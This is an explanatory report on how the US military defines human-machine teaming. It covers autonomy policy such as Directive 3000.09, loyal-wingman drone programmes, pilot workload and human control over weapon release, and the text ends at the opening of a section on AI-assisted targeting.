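# Human-machine teaming in the US military and its use in nuclear decisions and verification

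## What does the Department of Defense mean by human-machine teaming?

In human-machine teaming, people and AI or autonomous machines divide a military task and depend on each other's work. A driver with a navigation app is a civilian example. The app compares many routes against live traffic faster than any driver could, while the driver can see that the road ahead is flooded, ignore the app and take another road. The app also depends on drivers, because much of its traffic data comes from their phones.

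US defence officials use "human-machine teaming" for quite different arrangements, such as an analyst reviewing satellite images that a program has already sorted, or a pilot sending an uncrewed aircraft ahead to look for radars. The term is this broad partly because it began as two separate terms.

(The department has two names as well. An executive order of 5 September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary designation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress. Officials have used both names since then.)

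### Robert Work's two terms

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, put human-machine teaming at the centre of his Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon language, an offset is an advantage that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. Nuclear weapons served that purpose in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft did so from the 1970s on. Work told an audience in London on 10 September 2015 that the third offset would rest on human-machine collaboration and combat teaming (Defense News, *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy*, 2015). Pellerin (2015), writing for the department's own news service, reported that he also wanted new ways of organising and operating, because he did not think technology would be enough.

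Work used "collaboration" to mean machines that help people make decisions, according to the summary of his December 2015 speech in MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*. He used "combat teaming" to mean a person working with an uncrewed vehicle. NDU Press (2016) lists the two separately among his five building blocks for the strategy. In an account republished by Strategic Study India (2016), his example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter, because its mission system turns the aircraft into a hub of the battle network while the pilot makes the decisions. His example of combat teaming was the P-8A Poseidon, a crewed maritime patrol aircraft, operating in concert with the uncrewed MQ-4C Triton.

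A faulty decision aid does harm through a person who believes it and chooses badly, but who has a chance to notice the error, whereas a faulty uncrewed aircraft can fly to the wrong place or attack the wrong target by itself.

Even so, writers stopped distinguishing between the terms almost at once. After Work spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015, Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, used "human-machine teaming" for the whole idea. Two days after the speech, Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, did the same and described the aim as drawing on what people and machines are each uniquely good at. Both also used the word "centaur", which comes from chess. Work had reminded his audience that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Players then experimented with teams of people and computers, and in 2005 two amateurs running three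 ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who had computers of their own. People concluded that combining the two well could matter more than the strength of either.

The chess story is out of date, because engines are now so much stronger than any human player that a human partner adds little. War lacks the fixed rules and full view of the board that chess players have, so this hardly proves that people will become superfluous in it. But it suggests that a division of labour that suits one generation of machines can be wrong for the next.

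In May 2016, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work described the strategy as a hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to a new era of collaboration and combat teaming. He also had a practical motive, because there was far too much data for people to read. He estimated that handling it would take 20 million analysts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports his promise that the purpose was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not replace it, and his assurance that nobody was building Skynet, the murderous machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. In his own later account, *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, Work adds that the strategy's framers also expected "machine-machine" combat teaming, in which a team need not include a person.

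### The Air Force's doctrine note

Almost ten years later, the U.S. Air Force gave a fuller official treatment in *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, last published on 8 April 2025. The note is informational and not directive, so it does not bind anyone in the Air Force, the Army or the Navy.

Its division of strengths is close to Work's. Machines handle tasks that require speed and processing large amounts of data, while people supply context and judgement. The note also distinguishes automation from autonomy, which people often confuse. An automated system, such as a dishwasher, carries out steps set in advance. An autonomous system receives a goal and works out at least some of the steps itself. Engineers can test an automated system step by step, but they have to test an autonomous system in a sample of situations and hope that the sample resembles the ones it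 will meet.

The note then describes three ways to divide authority between humans and machines, all of which are found in a car. Each name includes the word "loop", which means the cycle from information to decision to action.

- **Human in the loop**: the machine recommends and a person decides. The navigation app proposes a route and the driver takes it or does not.
- **Human on the loop**: the machine's choice takes effect unless a person vetoes it. Adaptive cruise control slows down and speeds up by itself until the driver steps in.
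- **Human out of the loop**: the machine decides and no person can override it. An airbag goes off without asking anyone.

The Washington Times (2024) gives military examples of the first two, taken from a 2017 Army University Press journal. Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket and predicts its path, and a person then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Some US Navy ships carry defences that detect, track and fire on incoming missiles and fast aircraft without a human order, but the crew can override them.

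The Air Force prints these loop terms without endorsing them. There are decent reasons for holding back. The labels describe who has authority, and leave open whether that person has the time or the information to use it. A sailor with a veto and two seconds in which to use it is formally on the loop, but in practice the ship's computer has decided. The same goes for someone in the loop who approves every recommendation because there is no way to look behind it. (The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.)

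The note's rule that human judgement should increase with the harm a machine error could cause is probably more useful. A program that misfiles a maintenance record wastes a few hours of work, while one that mistakes a school bus for a missile carrier can kill the passengers. An error in nuclear deterrence, which the note comments on separately, could cause even more harm. The rule does not specify how much human judgement each level of harm requires. An officer still has to decide how serious an error would be, and whether a rare disaster should count for more than frequent small mistakes.

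### Army, Navy and joint usage

The Army still uses a narrower phrase, "manned-unmanned teaming", for crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together. On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the Army, issued guidance on autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists manned-unmanned teaming among the capabilities he wants in the field sooner, by fiscal year 2028. The list also includes autonomous fires, resupply by watercraft and breaching systems. In Work's terms, manned-unmanned teaming is combat teaming, which would not include a program that helps a staff officer choose a plan.

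There is less evidence of how the Navy defines human-machine teaming. In a speech, Deputy Secretary Work described the Navy's pairing of the P-8A with the Triton as teaming, but his example doesn't show how the Navy itself defines the term.

There seems to be no public definition shared by all the services. The obvious place for one is the joint doctrine on targeting, which lays down how US forces decide what to fire at, but the Pentagon did not publish the revision it approved in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The quoted passages describe current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates the action. According to the doctrine, AI will initiate actions in future systems while people monitor them, and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

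The doctrine uses "in the loop" slightly differently from the ordinary definition, since it looks at who starts the action rather than who makes the decision. A process can meet one definition and not the other, as when an AI starts it by proposing a target but a person must still approve the strike. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the disputed chapter may both be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

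A new organisation could eventually settle the vocabulary. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and winning "the cost exchange", and it does not use the word "teaming".

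### Whether a tool can be a teammate

In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue that the definition should include software with no physical form. This seems right, because a definition that covered only drones and robots would leave out the decision aids that Work called collaboration. An analyst and a sorting program can also depend on each other as closely as a pilot and a drone do.

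But if software counts as a teammate, it is hard to say what does not. Nobody would call a spreadsheet a teammate. The test in *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2022) is whether the members of a team depend on one another and have different roles in pursuit of a common goal. A spreadsheet fails because it does nothing until somebody types into it. An image program that flags vehicles for an analyst comes closer to passing, because it has a different role from the analyst, who relies on it to narrow the search. The program also depends on the analyst if the analyst's corrections go back into its training. Otherwise, the dependence runs mostly one way.

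Some critics would not call a computer a teammate under any test. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers who think of computers as teammates build worse products than those who think of them as powerful tools under human control. He is partly concerned about responsibility, because a program cannot share the blame as a human teammate can.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is about lethal decisions in combat. It does not discuss the word "teammate", but its argument bears on the term. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, radio intercepts supported their reports, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos writes that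 AI "computes; it does not judge", and he wants it to inform lethal decisions in ground combat among civilians but never make them.

Ramos's example weakens his argument because the mistake was made by experienced people who all agreed. He acknowledges this, and says that a system that merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. His case is therefore stronger on who should answer for a strike than on whether humans or machines would make fewer errors, which would have to be measured.

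Some of the Pentagon's own rules are consistent with the critics' view. An instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* summarises, classes AI-written code as "unverified input", as one would treat work from an unproven source. Developers stay fully accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security. This is still human-machine teaming in the sense that people and machines divide a task, a definition that does not require the machine to be a colleague.

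### Directive 3000.09 and the policy of 2026

The Department of Defense's binding rules are in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, and the latest known revision took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive applies to weapons and their functions, so it covers only part of human-machine teaming.

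The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This is so even if an operator can veto its actions, so a ship's defences that fire by themselves while the crew watches are autonomous weapons under the directive, although a human is on the loop.

Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive does not require a person in the loop for every shot. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) lists other safeguards: the weapons must function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow people to terminate an engagement. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises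 or operates the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The 2023 revision also added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials to work through and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense judged that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

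The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego wrote his letter in response to this order because he feared that a hurried rewrite would compress testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether a new text exists. In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. News coverage since September has not reported a reissue, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. For now, the January 2023 version is the one to use.

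Analysts disagree about what an updated directive should contain. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that the current definition is based on function, so it should already cover software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike, but people read it as if it were about drones and munitions. They want the definition to name any agent, whether in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, also finds the directive's scope too narrow for current AI.

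The CSIS proposal's great strength is that it follows from the directive's own wording. It is less precise where Bondar and Mande include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that schedules fuel deliveries could meet that description. The proposal would cover or exclude a program such as the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, depending on whether a person really makes a decision after the system's output and before the strike.

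The department's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, pushes for faster adoption. Its most contested provision requires vendors to accept that the military may put their models to "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets this policy as implying a reassessment of earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Trump's June memorandum then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and the same Horowitz who presented the 2023 directive,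 explains that the memorandum also places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes it more important that people in that chain can tell when a machine is wrong.

### Misses, false alarms, precision and recall

A machine that searches for things can miss something real or raise a false alarm by flagging something that is not there. Two percentages measure these errors: precision, the share of flagged items that are real, and recall, the share of real items that are flagged.

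Suppose satellite images show 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. A program flags 50 of them as candidates, meaning possible tanks that no person has yet confirmed. Sixteen of the 50 are tanks. The other 34 are false alarms, and the program has missed four tanks. Its precision is 16 out of 50, or 32%, and its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

Accuracy gives a commander very little information when targets are rare. This program classified 962 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as 96% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate and find no tanks.

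The operators can set the program to flag more vehicles. If it then flags 200, including 19 of the 20 tanks, recall rises to 95%, precision drops to 9.5%, and analysts have four times as many vehicles to check. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of a miss, the consequences of a false alarm and how many analysts are on shift.

Checking, a person's review of the output before anyone acts on it, changes both precision and recall. If an analyst reviews the 50 candidates and rejects 30 of the 34 false alarms and, by mistake, one real tank, 19 candidates remain, of which 15 are tanks. Precision rises from 32% to 79%, and recall falls from 80% to 75%. Checking cannot raise recall if the analyst looks only at candidates, because the four tanks the program missed are not among them. Finding those four would mean going through the other 950 vehicles, which is the work the program was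 supposed to save.

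## What is a loyal wingman, and how do pilot and aircraft divide the work?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and carries out tasks its pilot assigns. The name comes from fighter formations, in which the wingman flies beside the leader, watches for threats and attacks targets the leader points out. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed wingmen under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. This is probably the clearest example of what Robert Work called combat teaming.

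Loyal wingmen are attractive mostly because they let a commander put more aircraft in the air. They are uncrewed and cheaper than piloted aircraft, can carry some of the sensors and missiles, and can fly towards an enemy radar without risking a pilot. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) summarises a report on the idea by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. She envisioned drones carrying out air strikes, jamming and reconnaissance, and acting as decoys that draw out air defences. She also thought that a force with many drones would cope better with losses.

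The drones' price is classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters the service was meeting or beating its goal of one-third the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million or less per aircraft. It is unclear whether that includes the autonomy software, which the Air Force buys under other contracts. Three drones are better value than one F-35 only if together they can do more, and there seems to be no public test that compares them.

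### Where the idea came from

The Air Force Research Laboratory had a programme called Loyal Wingman in the 2010s. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) includes an image from the programme's concept video, which shows an F-35 flying among several combat drones. The laboratory then worked on aircraft and software in parallel. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone built by Kratos, later served as a stand-in for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and the Marine Corps has flown it with F-35Bs to practise suppressing air defences. The laboratory's Skyborg effort aimed to develop autonomy software that could run on more than one type of aircraft.

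Australia's own Loyal Wingman programme produced Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and US officials followed its experiments closely. The Ghost Bat, which is still in development, recently released a Small Diameter Bomb in a test off California with the US Navy and the Royal Australian Air Force, as Defense Daily reported in *In Recent Tests, MQ-28 Fires SDB, YFQ-42 Shoots AMRAAM*.

In April 2024 the Air Force chose two companies to build CCA prototypes. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, built the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and had already tried out much of the design on the XQ-67A, a jet it developed with the research laboratory. Anduril, a much younger company, built the YFQ-44A Fury. (The Y marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.)

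### One order, from the cockpit to the weapon

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a drone to guard a block of sky to the north while she deals with something else. The F-22 has one seat, so no second crew member can handle the drone for her.

She gives the order on a tablet and doesn't steer the drone herself. In this year's tests the tablet ran a program called Bashi. According to its maker, Autonodyne (2026), a pilot could use it to order tactical manoeuvres, change the points on the drone's route, or order a combat air patrol, which means staying in an area ready to intercept intruders.

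A datalink then carries the order to the drone. When an F-22 first directed a General Atomics drone, over Nevada in October 2025, the tablet fed a computing module in the fighter that accepts outside software, and matching L3Harris radios linked the two aircraft. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that this is difficult because the F-22 has older communications equipment than the F-35 and strictly limits its radio emissions. Those emissions can give away a stealthy aircraft, and every order to a drone adds another transmission.

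Mission autonomy software on board the drone turns the pilot's broad order into tactical actions. For a patrol, it has to work out where to fly and when to turn towards an intruder. *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) describes a Navy test on 11 December 2025 in which two real target drones flew with Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, while a computer simulated an F/A-18 fighter and two enemy aircraft. The virtual F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend certain patrol areas. When the simulated enemies tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered, according to the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR, 2026).

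Flight software does the rest of the flying. It takes an instruction, such as a new heading and altitude, and moves the control surfaces and throttle to carry it out. Autopilots have done this for decades, but they can still fail. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California, and Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* attributes the crash to an autopilot program error. Test flights of the type stopped for about six weeks, until General Atomics had a software fix.

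If the drone on patrol detects a hostile aircraft and is in a position to fire, the Air Force says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it promises that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". The announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, as saying that a CCA can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

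The two statements are consistent if the pilot approves a particular target and the drone then handles the mechanics, such as passing target data to the missile and releasing it at the right moment. But "parameters" could also mean a much wider condition, such as any aircraft that enters this block of sky in the next ten minutes. A person would still have made a decision, but before anyone knew what the target was, and the software would in effect select it. That would bring the aircraft close to the definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09. The Air Force does not appear to have explained how narrow the parameters have to be.

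The division of authority changes during a single order. The pilot is on the loop while the drone flies its patrol, but under the stated rule she is in the loop for firing.

### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

With most military aircraft, the company that builds the airframe also controls the software, so the government has to go back to that company for changes. The Air Force wants to avoid this with the CCA, so it buys the aircraft and the mission autonomy software under separate contracts.

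The arrangement depends on government-owned interface standards called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Any program that follows the standards should run on any aircraft that also follows them. The Air Force can then replace a vendor that falls behind, or add better tactics to aircraft it already owns. In early 2026 it tried this approach by pairing software from Collins Aerospace with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind with the YFQ-44A.

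According to MilitaryLeak (2026), an Anduril YFQ-44A took off in February and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks. The test is good evidence that the interfaces work, but it doesn't show which program performs better in combat or whether either performs well.

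The Air Force's software contracts of June 2026 keep the competition going. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists a pool of six vendors: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software suits operators' needs and feedback, which gives pilots some influence over the product. But they may reward software that is pleasant to use in peacetime, since nobody yet knows how any of it would perform in a war.

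Buying software this way also creates a problem for the pilot, because an update can change how the drone behaves even when the hardware stays the same. Shield AI expects the Air Force to eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Pilots learn what to expect from a human wingman over months of flying together. If the software changes every few days, some of what a pilot has learned about it will be wrong, and testers will have to decide how many of their old tests to repeat.

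### The flights and contracts of 2026

On 13 February, in a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-22 pilot again used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that has stood in for the CCA for more than five years. The pilot ordered manoeuvres, route changes, an air patrol and tasks against airborne threats. In General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the company's president called the execution flawless and praised the autonomy's ability to make "independent decisions" using the drone's own sensors, but did not specify which decisions. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the threat engagements as simulated and says the details were not disclosed.

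General Atomics and Anduril both won production contracts on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule. Between them, they are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The contracts cover the first three lots. Helfrich would not say how many aircraft each lot contains or how the two companies will share them, but he said the April crash played no part in the decision.

In July a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile. It launched an AIM-120, the Air Force's standard medium-range air-to-air weapon, over the Mojave Desert at a digital target that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Anduril called the event an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike" in a post quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with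 live-firing of missile* (2026). "Beyond-line-of-sight" could refer to the target, the radio link or both. The official announcement left out where the human operator was, what that person approved and whether the missile would have hit anything. The test therefore showed that the aircraft can launch a missile safely, but it showed less about how a person and a drone share an attack.

In October, an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA for the first time. The pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, lists the test units that took part and reports that the Air Force plans to use the data in further software work. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the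 specific manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the name of the software. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* soon reported Shield AI's claim that its Hivemind software carried out the pilot's orders.

In November, Shield AI announced another first, a 26 October flight in which several CCAs used Hivemind to fly in formation and practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The company did not disclose the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report. Shield AI presented this as a separate test from the F-22 flight. It shows drones coordinating with each other, so it does not prove that one pilot can direct a group of them.

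Later in November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. Both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. A spokesperson told reporters that the Air Force would release only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. To go from 150 at the end of the decade to 500 by 2032, it would have to add about 350 aircraft in roughly two years. For fiscal year 2027 it has requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and another $150 million in advance procurement for the following year. At $30 million per airframe, the $996.5 million would buy at most 33. The real price may well be lower, and later budgets could be much larger, but production would still have to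 speed up a great deal to meet the plan.

Some of the 1,000 will be new designs. Up to six could go forward in Increment 2, the programme's next round, whose concept phase may finish by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

### How many aircraft can one pilot supervise?

Nobody has given a firm public figure for how many drones will fly with each crewed fighter. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that people involved with the programme have suggested three to eight, and that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. An earlier plan to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 fighters, mentioned in New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, implies two each. The October flight used one drone.

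A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that flying her own jet leaves a pilot 30 seconds of spare attention in every minute, and that each drone needs 10 seconds. She can supervise three drones. If better software halves what each one needs, she can supervise six. (These numbers are invented. As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured the real ones in an F-22.)

The average also understates the pilot's workload, because drones in the same fight tend to need attention at the same time. If three of them find targets within ten seconds and each needs a decision about firing, the pilot has about three seconds for each. Better mission autonomy can free her from supervising routes and patrols, but not from firing decisions as long as a person must decide on every weapon release. More drones will usually mean more of those decisions. The Air Force could reduce their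 number by letting one approval cover several shots, which again raises the question of how wide the "parameters" may be.

#### The trouble with tablets

The cockpit tablet makes the problem worse. The Air Force's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included 142 tablet kits for F-22s, at about $86,000 each. In TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Michael Atwood of General Atomics recalls flying in a jet with such a tablet. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. This is one man's experience, but his company wants to sell these drones, so he had a reason to play down the difficulty.

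John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said in 2024 that a tablet may be the fastest way to begin experimenting but may not be "the end state". Lockheed has also said that its tablet can control multiple drones from an F-22 or F-35. In its 2024 flight tests, though, a "battle manager" in the back seat of an L-39 trainer gave orders to the stand-in drones and, unlike an F-22 pilot, did not also have to fly the aircraft.

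#### What the experiments measured

One simulator study, described by PsyPost, comes close to the CCA pilot's job. Pilots monitored four CCAs at a time, reported unusual behaviour and chose one of the four to strike a ground target. Each pilot went through six scenarios. One drone made errors in four of them, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two, so four of the 24 drones each pilot monitored were faulty. The design is good for testing whether pilots can pick out one bad drone among reliable ones, but less useful for predicting what happens on a long deployment, when a fault may turn up once in hundreds of flights and pilots have stopped expecting one.

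Public wargames don't appear to have measured the pilot's workload, and they would measure it poorly because players move drones around a map without also having to fly a fighter.

Most of the flight evidence is about trust. Trust affects workload because a pilot who trusts a drone too little will keep checking on it and gain nothing from its autonomy. A pilot who trusts it too much may not notice when it goes wrong, which is another example of automation bias.

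The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, took up the question in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, begun in 2019, using dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft, as the test problem. In a simulated dogfight in August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over several days with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In later dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI, according to the U.S. Air Force. These results are encouraging about the AI's flying but are little evidence of whether pilots would trust it in combat, when they would have other things to do, because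 the safety pilots' job was to watch the AI.

To study trust under those conditions, DARPA's researchers put pilots in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. Highland, Schnell and colleagues describe one such experiment in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine pilots each flew nine combat scenarios, working on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that was flying their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked eye movements, mental workload and performance on the task. They found signals that may indicate trust from moment to moment. Earlier studies had mostly assessed trust with questionnaires afterwards.

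They could not yet tell whether the trust was appropriate, too high or too low, which is what matters for the CCA. A pilot may have stopped looking at the autonomy because she correctly judged that it was doing fine or because she forgot about it, and her eye movements could look much the same in both cases.

Smith and Schnell (2026) later tested a remedy in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. Pilots did combat tasks in live flight while the researchers simulated autonomous agents' control of the aircraft. Some runs included a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. With it, the pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The lower workload is promising, but more trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it.

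These Iowa pilots all sat in the aircraft that the AI was flying or appearing to fly. They could feel every turn, and a serious mistake could have killed them. A CCA pilot would be flying a different aircraft, perhaps many miles away, and would see the drone mainly as a symbol on a screen. The findings on divided attention probably apply in part to CCA pilots, but I would be surprised if trust worked the same way in both situations.

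#### Cropsey's warning and the programme's reply

Senior officers still consider workload a problem. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation and training conference that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelms them in real time. Connecting drones and their sensors could add to it, and he warned that "we risk drowning people in the data". His warning carries more weight than an outside critic's because his office oversees the purchase of these aircraft. Penney had warned four years earlier that pilots could be overwhelmed.

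His answer was to make the pilot's decisions simple even though the battle is complex. He compared this to a phone, which is complicated inside but easy to use. He also wants crews to make their mistakes in virtual environments before trying the same thing in the air.

The programme also relies on the aircraft's autonomy. According to Scielzo and Lin, the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board made it a defining trait of a CCA that it can carry out high-level orders, which reduces the pilot's workload. The Air Force has also given prototypes to an Experimental Operations Unit, whose airmen fly sorties and work out tactics before the production aircraft arrive. This meets Penney's demand that operators be involved early in development.

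The reply is reasonable, but so far it mostly describes a design goal. The October flight showed that a pilot can give one drone broad orders. To show that the workload stays manageable, the Air Force would have to publish how pilots perform with two, four and six drones while flying their own aircraft against an opponent who is trying to confuse them. Avoiding collisions is also difficult, and in March 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon of the Marine Corps said his service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone next to an F-35 without the two "hitting each other".

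### If the link is lost

The Air Force says a human operator keeps command and control "at all times," but that depends on a working datalink, which an enemy will try to jam. The Air Force does not appear to have explained publicly what a CCA does if the link is jammed.

A drone that loses its link could fly home, circle while it tries to reconnect, or carry on with its last order. Mission autonomy makes the last option possible because the drone can keep flying a patrol without constant instructions. It might still be useful as a scout or a decoy.

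Weapons make a lost link harder to handle. If only a person may decide to release a weapon, a drone that has lost contact should not fire at anything new. It is less clear whether it should still attack a target that the pilot approved a few seconds before the link failed. The pilot could no longer call off the attack if she noticed that the target was a friendly aircraft.

A strict rule also has a military drawback. If every armed drone holds its fire once it loses contact, an enemy can stop them all from firing by jamming their communications, without shooting any down. Commanders would then have a strong reason to ask for wider permissions before take-off, and people would make the decision to fire at the mission briefing instead of at the moment of firing.

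## How does an AI detection become an approved target?

A pilot directing a drone may have seconds to decide on a shot, but US doctrine expects staffs on the ground to choose most targets well before take-off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out the process, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for attack or some other action. A truck that AI detects in a satellite image is therefore not yet a target. Someone still has to find out what the truck does for the enemy and whether US forces may lawfully attack it.

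The unpublished April 2026 revision may have changed some details, but the main steps seem to remain. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated August, still includes lessons on vetting, validation and collateral damage estimation.

### From a box on a screen to the commander's list

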